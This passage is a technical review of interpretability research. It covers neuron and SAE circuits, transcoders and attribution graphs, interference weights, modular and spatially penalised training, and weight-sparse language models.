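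The neurons also did well when the researchers ranked units without paired prompts, and when they replaced ablated activations with zero instead of the mean. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B is a little weaker. Neuron circuits in these models were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but Arora and colleagues say only that they came close to the SAE circuits.

These circuits cover only part of the mechanism, because the candidate units were all MLP neurons. The attention heads, which move the subject's number across the sentence, kept running in every test. Agreement is also an easy behaviour with a fixed template. To try something harder, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions,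 which fell into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes a neat explanation likely even if it is wrong, so the interventions are better evidence. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

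If ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, an SAE needs some other advantage, such as clearer labels, to justify its extra training and reconstruction error. The result also affects the case for built-in sparsity, because a study that compares a specially trained sparse model with a dense one will make the dense model look worse than it is if it uses a poor set of units or a weak ranking method for the dense model. Still, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret without help.

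### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit can be necessary and sufficient on average but still describe a task poorly, because its units might change from one example to the next or be units that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026) measured both problems in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

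For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the top 10% of units form an individual circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. Consistency is the share of a typical individual circuit that the task circuit covers. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop on the same task when the other five tasks' circuits are set to zero instead. A specificity near zero means that removing the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

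| Units | Consistency: integrated gradients, RelP | Specificity gap in percentage points: integrated gradients, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits made of large units were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of circuits made of neurons. The large-unit circuits overlapped because they shared MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks' circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Earlier researchers had taken overlap between two tasks' circuits as a sign that the model uses one algorithm for both. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which makes that inference unsafe.

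SAE latents gave similar results to neurons when Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using latents from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons, and the latents were only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani call this result preliminary, and it covers only one model and one set of SAEs, but it agrees with the finding that latents and neurons give equally sparse circuits.

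The low consistency of neurons may be partly due to the size of the circuits. Ten per cent of a model's neurons is more than 20,000, and even 1%, the smallest setting Li and Subramani tried, keeps more than 2,000, but Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for agreement. Most of the neurons in a circuit may therefore be marginal, with ranks that depend on the wording of the prompt. Removing the few neurons that recurred hurt accuracy on most tasks much more than removing a random set of the same size.

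For the same task and model, the circuits found with integrated gradients and with RelP shared 23% of the heads and blocks that appeared in either. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so anyone claiming to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour needs to state the method and the units used.

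### Transcoders

A list of nodes doesn't show how they work together. Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections among 1,000 neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Connections between SAE latents are hard to analyse for a different reason, which is that a layer of nonlinear neurons sits between the latents before an MLP and those after it. The effect of one latent on another therefore depends on everything else in the input.

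Transcoders, proposed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), remove this obstacle. A transcoder works like an SAE, except that it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Once trained, it can replace the MLP. The nonlinearity is then inside each latent, and the path from one latent's decoder direction to a later latent's encoder is a plain sum of products.

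Models often build up one feature over several consecutive layers. Separate transcoders would represent it again at each layer, which lengthens every path in the circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore used cross-layer transcoders. A latent in one of these reads the residual stream at a single layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

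predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k → ℓ) × (latents at layer k)

The team trained all the layers together. They used up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy prompts, keeping only those on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Even so, small errors at each layer build up and make the replacement model differ from the original too often to simply be used in its place.

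### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues got an exact match by building a local replacement model, which applies to only one prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns and rescaling factors. They then held these fixed, replaced the MLPs with the transcoder, and added an error term at every layer and token position to correct the remaining difference. The resulting model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt. Without the corrections, the replacement matches the original on about half of prompts, a gap that Barez and colleagues stress.

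The local model can be drawn as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the linear path from source to target. The edges into a latent add up to its whole input on that prompt. If a latent with activation 3 reaches a later one by a path of strength 0.5, and a latent with activation 2 reaches it by a path of strength −0.25, the edges have weights 1.5 and −0.5. The later latent's input is then 1, and it activates if that exceeds its threshold.

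Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An automatic pruning step keeps only the strongest paths to the output. With the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. A person then labels the remaining latents, groups those with similar roles, and tests the resulting explanation by changing latents in the original model.

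For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right and the ones digit was wrong, as expected from the graph. The researchers warn against reading much into which wrong digit appears. The 8 matches the last digit of 9+9, but reversing the latents for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would match 6+6.

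Fixing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic, but the graph then shows what information moved from one token to another without showing why the model attended there. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention, which the graph does not show.

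Error nodes are a second gap because they have no incoming edges, so any influence that begins at one is unexplained. A replacement score of 1 would mean that every path to the output ran from the input tokens through latents alone. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a study of how to share active latents among layers, compared four designs, the best of which scored 0.617. An earlier per-layer rule with the same number of latents scored 0.577.

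### Connections that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so a researcher would need a great many of them to learn what a model does in general. The alternative is to read the connections between latents directly, using virtual weights. A virtual weight is the dot product of one latent's decoder direction with a later latent's encoder, and it is the same on every prompt.

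Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because latents share the residual stream. In the earlier triangle example, a table of virtual weights would list the interference of −0.5 between each pair of features as a real connection, although it exists only because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Researchers call such connections interference weights. They do no harm if the two features never occur together, but they can be as large as the weights that matter. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes names of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games. Reweighting by how often two latents are active together removed many of these, and also moved some connections with virtual weights close to zero up the list.

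In a later Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to identify interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to the model's MLP and wrote out all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million in total, including those that pass through attention.

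One of these weights affects how the model spells ACETYLCHOLINE. The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. No transcoder lies on this path, so an imperfect dictionary can't be the cause.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove a weight, and a negative value means that the weight does harm. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far the weight moves the model's predictions in either direction. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is:

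effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p)

Under this formula, a large weight can have almost no effect. Doubling w multiplies the effectiveness by 4, but if other paths lower the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.00001, the effectiveness falls by a factor of about 9,000. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was around a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", whose targets were all plausible capital-letter continuations.

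The original model's loss, its prediction error measured in nats, was 3.38. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Effectiveness doesn't completely separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The two were mixed in the middle of the range, and all the sampled weights were helpful only at the very top.

The number of helpful weights was discouragingly large. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole set. Many of those are too small to tell apart from zero. But keeping 90% of the total measured helpfulness still takes 2.43% of the set, or about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Expanding the model into readable parts and discarding the interference therefore left more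 to read than the original model, though each part may be easier to understand. Cutting the set to 1%, roughly the size of the original, made the model's predictions much worse.

Turner and colleagues attribute the problem more to the choice of parts than to the model. The transcoder had several polysemantic latents, the attention heads were probably polysemantic too, and a computation that looks dense in one set of coordinates can be sparse in another. They doubt that ranking the same weights better would help much. It is not known whether better coordinates exist, and the tiny model does not directly show how the problem grows with model size.

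### Right answers by a different route

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's outputs, but it may compute them differently from the MLP. Because the transcoder stands in for a step of the model's computation, this can lead to false claims about how the model works. An SAE carries less of this risk because it describes what the activations contain.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note that he calls very preliminary, built an example in which the right answer is known. The model to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

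|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a new latent that activates on that input and produces the whole output. The original model has no special mechanism for that input. The sparsity penalty caused the change, because memorising the repeated input takes one active latent instead of three.

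Both solutions give the same answer on the repeated input, but they differ when the input changes. Suppose the new latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number drops to 0.5, the latent also drops to 0.5 and contributes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the correct answer is (0.5, 1, 1). An attribution graph built on this transcoder would wrongly show the first number influencing the second and third outputs.

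One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the MLP's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorised latent, although some other latents remained slightly wrong. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small responses that have no function.

He also points out that an ordinary transcoder has little room to use a different algorithm from the original model's, because it replaces one layer at a time and must produce the right activations after each. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because an early latent can write the answer directly to a later layer. A post on the forum LessWrong, which became the 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, describes a test of how this freedom affects what the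 transcoder learns.

A small network has weights set by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons. Two of them compute ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), so one of them equals 1 if a and b differ, and both equal 0 if a and b match. The other two do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which adds all four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. The computation has two steps, and the network no longer computes the function if the second layer's neuron is removed.

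A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected matching pairs. All eight wrote to both layers, so a circuit drawn from this transcoder runs straight from the inputs to the answer and omits the intermediate step. Separate transcoders, each trained on one layer, kept the two steps, and their second-layer latents read only the first layer's results.

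The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it increases only slightly when an active latent writes to more layers. The penalty for each active latent depends on the length of all its decoder directions joined into one long vector. A latent that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4.

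Real models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside latents for words about selling. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

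The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't settle which account is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The two kinds of transcoder came from different sources, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. A lookup table is practical for 16 inputs but might not be for the variety of real text. One commenter on the post objected that the toy transcoder gives the right output on every input it was built for, and that the missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. He suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1.

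One proposed fix is to penalise a latent separately for each layer it writes to. Another commenter tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers. Until a training method solves the problem, the strongest check is to interrupt the connection between two layers in the original model. If the behaviour fails, the later layer was using the earlier one's result, and a graph that omits the step is wrong. Circuits made of the model's own neurons avoid this particular risk because they don't rely on a trained substitute, which could have learned a different method.

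## Training networks to split into modules

Designers can train a network so that its weights fall into groups with few connections between them. Researchers could then study one group at a time, and ignore much of the model when they search the trained network for a circuit. This helps only if each group also has its own function. The training methods below do reduce the connections between groups, at least in small networks, but the evidence that the groups have separate functions is much weaker.

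### Measuring how well a network splits

The usual measure comes from graph theory. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each neuron as a vertex and each weight as an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The graph leaves out biases and the data. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each vertex is a channel, which holds the output of one filter.

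The normalised cut scores a division of the neurons into groups:

normalised cut = sum over groups of (edge weight leaving the group) / (total edge weight at the group's neurons)

An edge inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for the neuron at each end.

A small example has four neurons, with a and c in one layer and b and d in the next. Weights of 1 connect a to b and c to d, and weights of 0.05 connect a to d and c to b. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, each has a total edge weight of 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, counting the internal edge once for each neuron it connects, and 0.1 of that total leaves the group. The normalised cut is 2 × 0.1/2.1, or about 0.095. Grouping the neurons by layer instead would send every edge out of its group, giving a cut of 2, the highest possible value for two groups. Dividing the cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge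 weight that leaves it, which is just under 5% for the better grouping.

A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from a matrix, the normalised Laplacian:

L = I − D⁻¹A

Here A contains the edge weights and D contains each neuron's total edge weight. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups neurons with similar coordinates. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for all four neurons. The second separates the two groups, with a value of 1 for a and b and −1 for c and d. Its eigenvalue is 0.095, the same as the normalised cut. They match exactly only because the example is so symmetrical, but in general a low eigenvalue means a good split exists.

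A cut can also be low because most weights are zero or a few are much larger than the rest, since even a random arrangement of such weights may split fairly well. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the network again and compare the cuts. In the four-neuron example, there are six ways to place the two strong weights. In two of them, the strong weights share no neuron and the cut is again 0.095. In the other four, they meet at one neuron and the best possible split has a cut of about 1.02. With thousands of weights, a shuffled network is very unlikely to reproduce the original arrangement.

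### What ordinary training produces

Much the same team published the first results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper partly replaced. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images. They then pruned the networks in steps until 90% of the weights were zero, and compared each pruned network with 320 shuffled copies of itself.

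With four groups, seven of ten networks trained on handwritten digits had a lower cut than all of their shuffles. All ten did with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. This is surprising, because dropout discourages neurons from relying on a few others. Lange et al. also found that dropout greatly increased modularity in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, only one of ten networks trained without dropout had a lower cut than all of its shuffles.

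These differences are reliable in some settings, but small. The digit networks with dropout had an average cut of 1.84, compared with 2.04 for their shuffles. This means about 46% of a typical group's edge weight left the group, compared with 51% after shuffling. The 2020 paper describes the networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. A lower cut than every shuffle shows that training has arranged the weights, but a group can't be studied alone when it shares nearly half its edge weight with the rest of the network.

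The team also checked whether the arrangement comes from learning or just from repeated weight updates. They trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. After pruning, these networks split no better than their shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten split better than every shuffle. So some of the structure does seem to come from learning, even when the networks are only memorising random labels.

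In 2021, Filan and colleagues extended the work to larger image classifiers that other researchers had trained, and found them more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights. In their own small convolutional networks, pruning did not make the split better than it was with shuffled weights. Results for the simpler networks were similar with four, seven, ten or twelve groups, but with two groups none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

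One experiment tested whether networks become more clusterable when their task has separate parts. Each input held two narrow images side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, so either was enough to answer. In the other, the answer was the sum of the two classes modulo 10, so a network could process each half separately and then combine the results. Relative to their shuffles, networks trained on the sums were more clusterable than those trained on the first version, but their normalised cuts were no lower in absolute terms.

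### Adding the split to the training objective

Because the eigenvalues of L change smoothly with the weights, designers can include them in the loss. Filan and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier, penalising the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, and measured the cut with twelve groups before and after pruning.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruned | Normalised cut | Cut after shuffling | Networks beating all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
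|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the cut, but shuffling the same weights lowered it further, so the improvement must have come from the weights' sizes rather than their positions. With pruning, the penalty did lead to a better arrangement, although a typical group still had 46% of its edge weight on connections to other groups. The penalty also raised the pruned networks' error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small.

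A method that takes less compute acts only once, before training starts. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which leaves the average size of the weights unchanged. The method made simple networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, especially when combined with pruning, but a milder version had little effect on convolutional networks.

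### Giving neurons positions in space

In the brain, long connections take up space and energy. An artificial network has no such cost, and nothing in its usual loss distinguishes nearby neurons from distant ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which assigns every neuron a position and charges for the length of its connections:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over weights of (connection length × |weight|)

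The full version also includes a small penalty on biases. A weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the penalty over a distance of 4, but only 0.5 over a distance of 1. If all distances were equal, the formula would reduce to an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, which makes a network sparse but does not encourage related neurons to be close together.

Gradient descent can get stuck with a useful connection between two distant neurons, because it would have to weaken that connection before building a shorter one. The method therefore also swaps the positions of neurons. About every 200 steps, it takes the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and tests whether swapping each one with another neuron in the layer would reduce the penalty on long connections. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves, so the network computes the same function and only the connection lengths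 change.

On small problems, this produced networks whose structure is visible in a drawing. One network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. Another learned to combine permutations of four objects. Only nine of its embedding neurons stayed active, the number that group theory predicts, and one of them distinguished even permutations from odd ones. Liu and colleagues drew every weight as a line with thickness proportional to its size, so the drawings can't show whether the connections between modules are zero or just weak.

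On classification tasks, accuracy fell slightly for handwritten digits, from 98.5% to 98.0%, and stayed at 100% for several simpler tasks. For the three sets of formulas, the errors remained small but rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11.

Separate modules sometimes worked together on the same task. A network trained to add two numbers and return the remainder after dividing by 59 formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, in which the modules jointly produce each answer. Understanding only one module would therefore not be enough to explain how the network adds any particular pair of numbers.

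### Does the spatial penalty help circuit discovery?

Liu and colleagues hoped that their method would make other interpretability tools work better. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this by training five networks on handwritten digits, each in a different way, and running the same automated search on all of them. To find a circuit for closed loops, the search applied activation patching to pairs of digits such as 3 and 8 and kept the neurons in each layer that brought the outputs closest together. A second search used pairs such as 4 and 9 to find a circuit for straight lines.

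The output gap in the table is the distance between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, so lower is better.

| Training method | Output gap, loops | Output gap, lines | Circuit sparsity, loops | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 with distances | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
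| L1 with distances and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

The full method did best on every measure, but the ordinary L1 penalty achieved most of the same advantage over the dense network. For straight lines, the gaps of 1.38 and 1.33 are well within each other's margins of error. Distances and swaps made a clearer difference for loops, though the circuits' accuracy on the relevant digits rose only from 96.08% to 97.04%. The search was less than 2% faster than on the dense network. Swapping also made training much slower and increased its memory use by about half.

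The margins of error came from resampling the images, not from training more networks, so they don't cover variation between training runs. The loop circuit's label is also uncertain, because a circuit could tell a 3 from an 8 by some feature other than the closed loops and score just as well. Nainani adds that training for modules might squeeze more unrelated features into each remaining neuron, which could make a smaller circuit harder to read. The experiment is better evidence for sparse weights than for modules.

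### Modules in reinforcement-learning agents

The spatial penalty has produced clearer modules in networks that control movement. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied it to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents moved around tiny grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to reach the correct one of two keys. Each agent's policy network, which had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, received the coordinates of nearby objects and chose a direction.

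Soligo and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the logarithm of a weight's size, log(1 + |w|). An ordinary L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. The logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for one weight of 2, so training more strongly favors concentrating computation in fewer connections. The researchers also pruned the networks and then trained them further without the penalty.

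As the penalty increased, separate modules formed for the different axes of movement. Swapping also moved the inputs, which placed horizontal coordinates near the actions for moving left and right. In the obstacle games the modules eventually became completely separate, but in the key game both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, because the agent needed it to choose either direction.

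Stronger penalties also moderately reduced the agents' success rate, and networks in the obstacle games relied more on information about the goal and less on information about the obstacles. The training therefore changed the policy as well as making it easier to interpret, which matters when trying to understand how an agent avoids danger.

Larger networks would need an automatic way to find the modules. The standard Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with high modularity Q, often split one module into several pieces along the layers. Soligo and colleagues added a step that merges neighbouring groups when this improves the sum of two scores. One is isolation, the share of the weight touching a group that stays inside it. The other is how well the groups match a separate grouping based on which neurons' activations rise and fall together. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% on average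 and the match with the activation-based grouping by 33.7%.

The procedure chooses groups partly for how well they match activity, so a good match isn't independent evidence that the groups have separate functions. The researchers therefore also tested what each module did by editing its weights before running the agents. The tasks were about as favourable to modules as possible, because each axis had its own coordinates and actions. The results don't show that modules would form as neatly when the parts of a task share most of their information.

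### Penalising connections between fixed clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a more direct penalty, on models that included a language model. The work followed Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, a later version of which Golechha has withdrawn. The 2025 method divides each layer's inputs and outputs into equal clusters before training and rewards the network for keeping its weights inside them:

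C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

loss = prediction loss − λC

With k equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 1/k. Golechha and colleagues first looked for clusters in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. Even with only two clusters, the best they found had a C of about 0.6, not far above the random value of 0.5. When they trained for clusterability, arbitrary blocks of neurons worked as well as clusters found by searching in advance, because training could arrange the computation to fit the blocks.

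Because C uses squared weights, it is sensitive to a few large connections between clusters, but many small ones barely affect it. Suppose a layer has four equal clusters, with every weight equal to 1 inside clusters and 0.1 between them. C is 0.97, which suggests nearly complete separation, yet 23% of the layer's total absolute weight is between clusters. Small connections can carry a lot of information together, so a cluster may still depend on the others even when C is high.

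The models still learned their tasks under the penalty. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition with every component completely clusterable, and a clustered CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% accurate on each class. To see what the clusters did, the researchers turned off one cluster at a time, or all but one. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text with four clusters in its MLP weights. Most correct predictions then needed only one or two clusters, whereas many needed three or four in a copy fine-tuned without the penalty.

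Neither result establishes that the clusters specialise. A random quarter of an ordinary network's neurons might also handle some classes much better than others, so the pattern for deer and trucks needs to be compared with groups of neurons in an unclustered network. In GPT-2, when one cluster is enough for a prediction, other clusters may be enough too. Golechha and colleagues found that the four clusters were about equally useful, but four nearly identical clusters would be as well.

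The team later revised the paper as *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, with a more cautious conclusion. According to Zhang's summary in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), convolutional networks trained for clusterability had smaller circuits for each class, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

The smaller circuits also don't necessarily mean that the clusters have divided the task between them. Golechha and colleagues measured a circuit as the share of the model's parameters left after an automated search had removed every connection that didn't contribute. In a fully clustered layer with four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible weights are already zero or nearly so, and the search can remove them immediately. A circuit that used every remaining weight would still count as only 25% of the layer. Some of the reduction could therefore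 come from the missing weights alone, as in the pruned vision transformers that Zhang studied, whose circuits had fewer weights but no fewer nodes. A smaller circuit may still save a researcher time.

### Why separate wiring can leave functions shared

In Béna and Goodman's two-digit toy networks from the first section, the groups of neurons specialised only when almost no connections remained between them. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) again found only weak specialisation with much smaller groups of 25 neurons, even at modularity values above 0.4.

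At a Q of 0.4, 11% of the possible connections between the groups remain, or about 69 in each direction for groups of this size. If all connections were equally strong, 10% of each group's edge weight would be on connections outside the group. In the clusterability experiments of Filan and colleagues, that share was about 46% even with both the eigenvalue penalty and pruning. The two kinds of network differ in design and in the number of groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if 10% was enough to prevent strong specialisation on a task designed to encourage it, there is little reason to expect strong specialisation at 46%.

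Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions to find out what does lead to specialisation. When the two digits were often the same, knowing one revealed a lot about the other, and the groups did not specialise. Limited resources encouraged specialisation. If both groups received both digits, they began to specialise only when each was too small to recognise both digits on its own. If each group received its own digit, the number of connections between the groups mattered most. Forcing each group's output through a narrow layer of five neurons also increased specialisation.

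These results suggest why penalising cross-connections may not be enough to make groups of neurons specialise. Training reinforces whatever improves the output, so a group with spare neurons and access to the relevant information can learn the same function as another group. The clusters in GPT-2 had plenty of spare neurons, and they also had plenty of access to information because the penalty applied to the MLP weights but not to attention, which could still move information between clusters. The axis modules in the grid games had small networks and largely separate inputs and outputs, which is closer to the conditions under which Béna and Goodman saw specialisation.

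Specialisation can also change while a network processes an input. In the same toy networks, it rose and fell depending on when each digit arrived and how much information could pass between the groups, so a single label for each module would not describe it fully.

"Function" is also ambiguous, since it can mean how neurons respond to the input (upstream) or how they affect the output (downstream). Lange et al. grouped neurons by upstream and downstream measures. Measures of the same type usually gave similar groups, but the two types agreed little with each other. A module that looks specialised because one kind of image activates it may therefore contribute to many different outputs.

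Designers can also train groups of neurons to have separate functions and let separate wiring develop as a result. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained with a penalty on how much information one group's activity carries about another's. One task required the network to remember two independent streams of information. Neurons trained without the penalty responded to a mixture of both streams, even though the task kept them separate. When the penalty was added, the groups developed separate functions first and separate wiring afterwards. The researchers fixed the two groups in advance and used simple tasks, so it isn't known whether the method works when the number of useful modules is unknown or when the modules have to cooperate closely.

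## Training language models with most weights at zero

Weight-sparse training limits how many individual weights can differ from zero, without sorting neurons into groups. Training determines which weights those are. Nearly every possible connection is exactly zero, so a researcher can safely ignore it, whereas the penalties in the previous section left many weak connections in place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models this way and found some circuits simple enough to draw in full. These models need far more compute than dense models of the same ability.

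### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Two versions of GPT-4 generated the training data, which consists of about 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive Python code and 25 billion tokens of more varied Python code.

Each training step starts with an ordinary update to all the weights. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, and only two can be nonzero after each step. They start a step at 0.5, −0.03, 0 and 0, and the update changes them to 0.49, −0.02, 0.025 and 0.001. The first and third are now the largest, so they stay and the other two become zero. Because the update also applies to weights that are zero, a missing connection can come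 back, and the pattern of connections can change during training.

A network that starts out this sparse trains poorly, so the researchers begin with a dense network and steadily lower the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. They also raise the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of nonzero weights, so cutting that number to a quarter doubles the rate. Without this adjustment, the gradual reduction brought no benefit. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training.

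The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings, and every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. Activations have a milder limit. Wherever a component reads from the residual stream, computes a value or writes a result, the model keeps roughly the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero.

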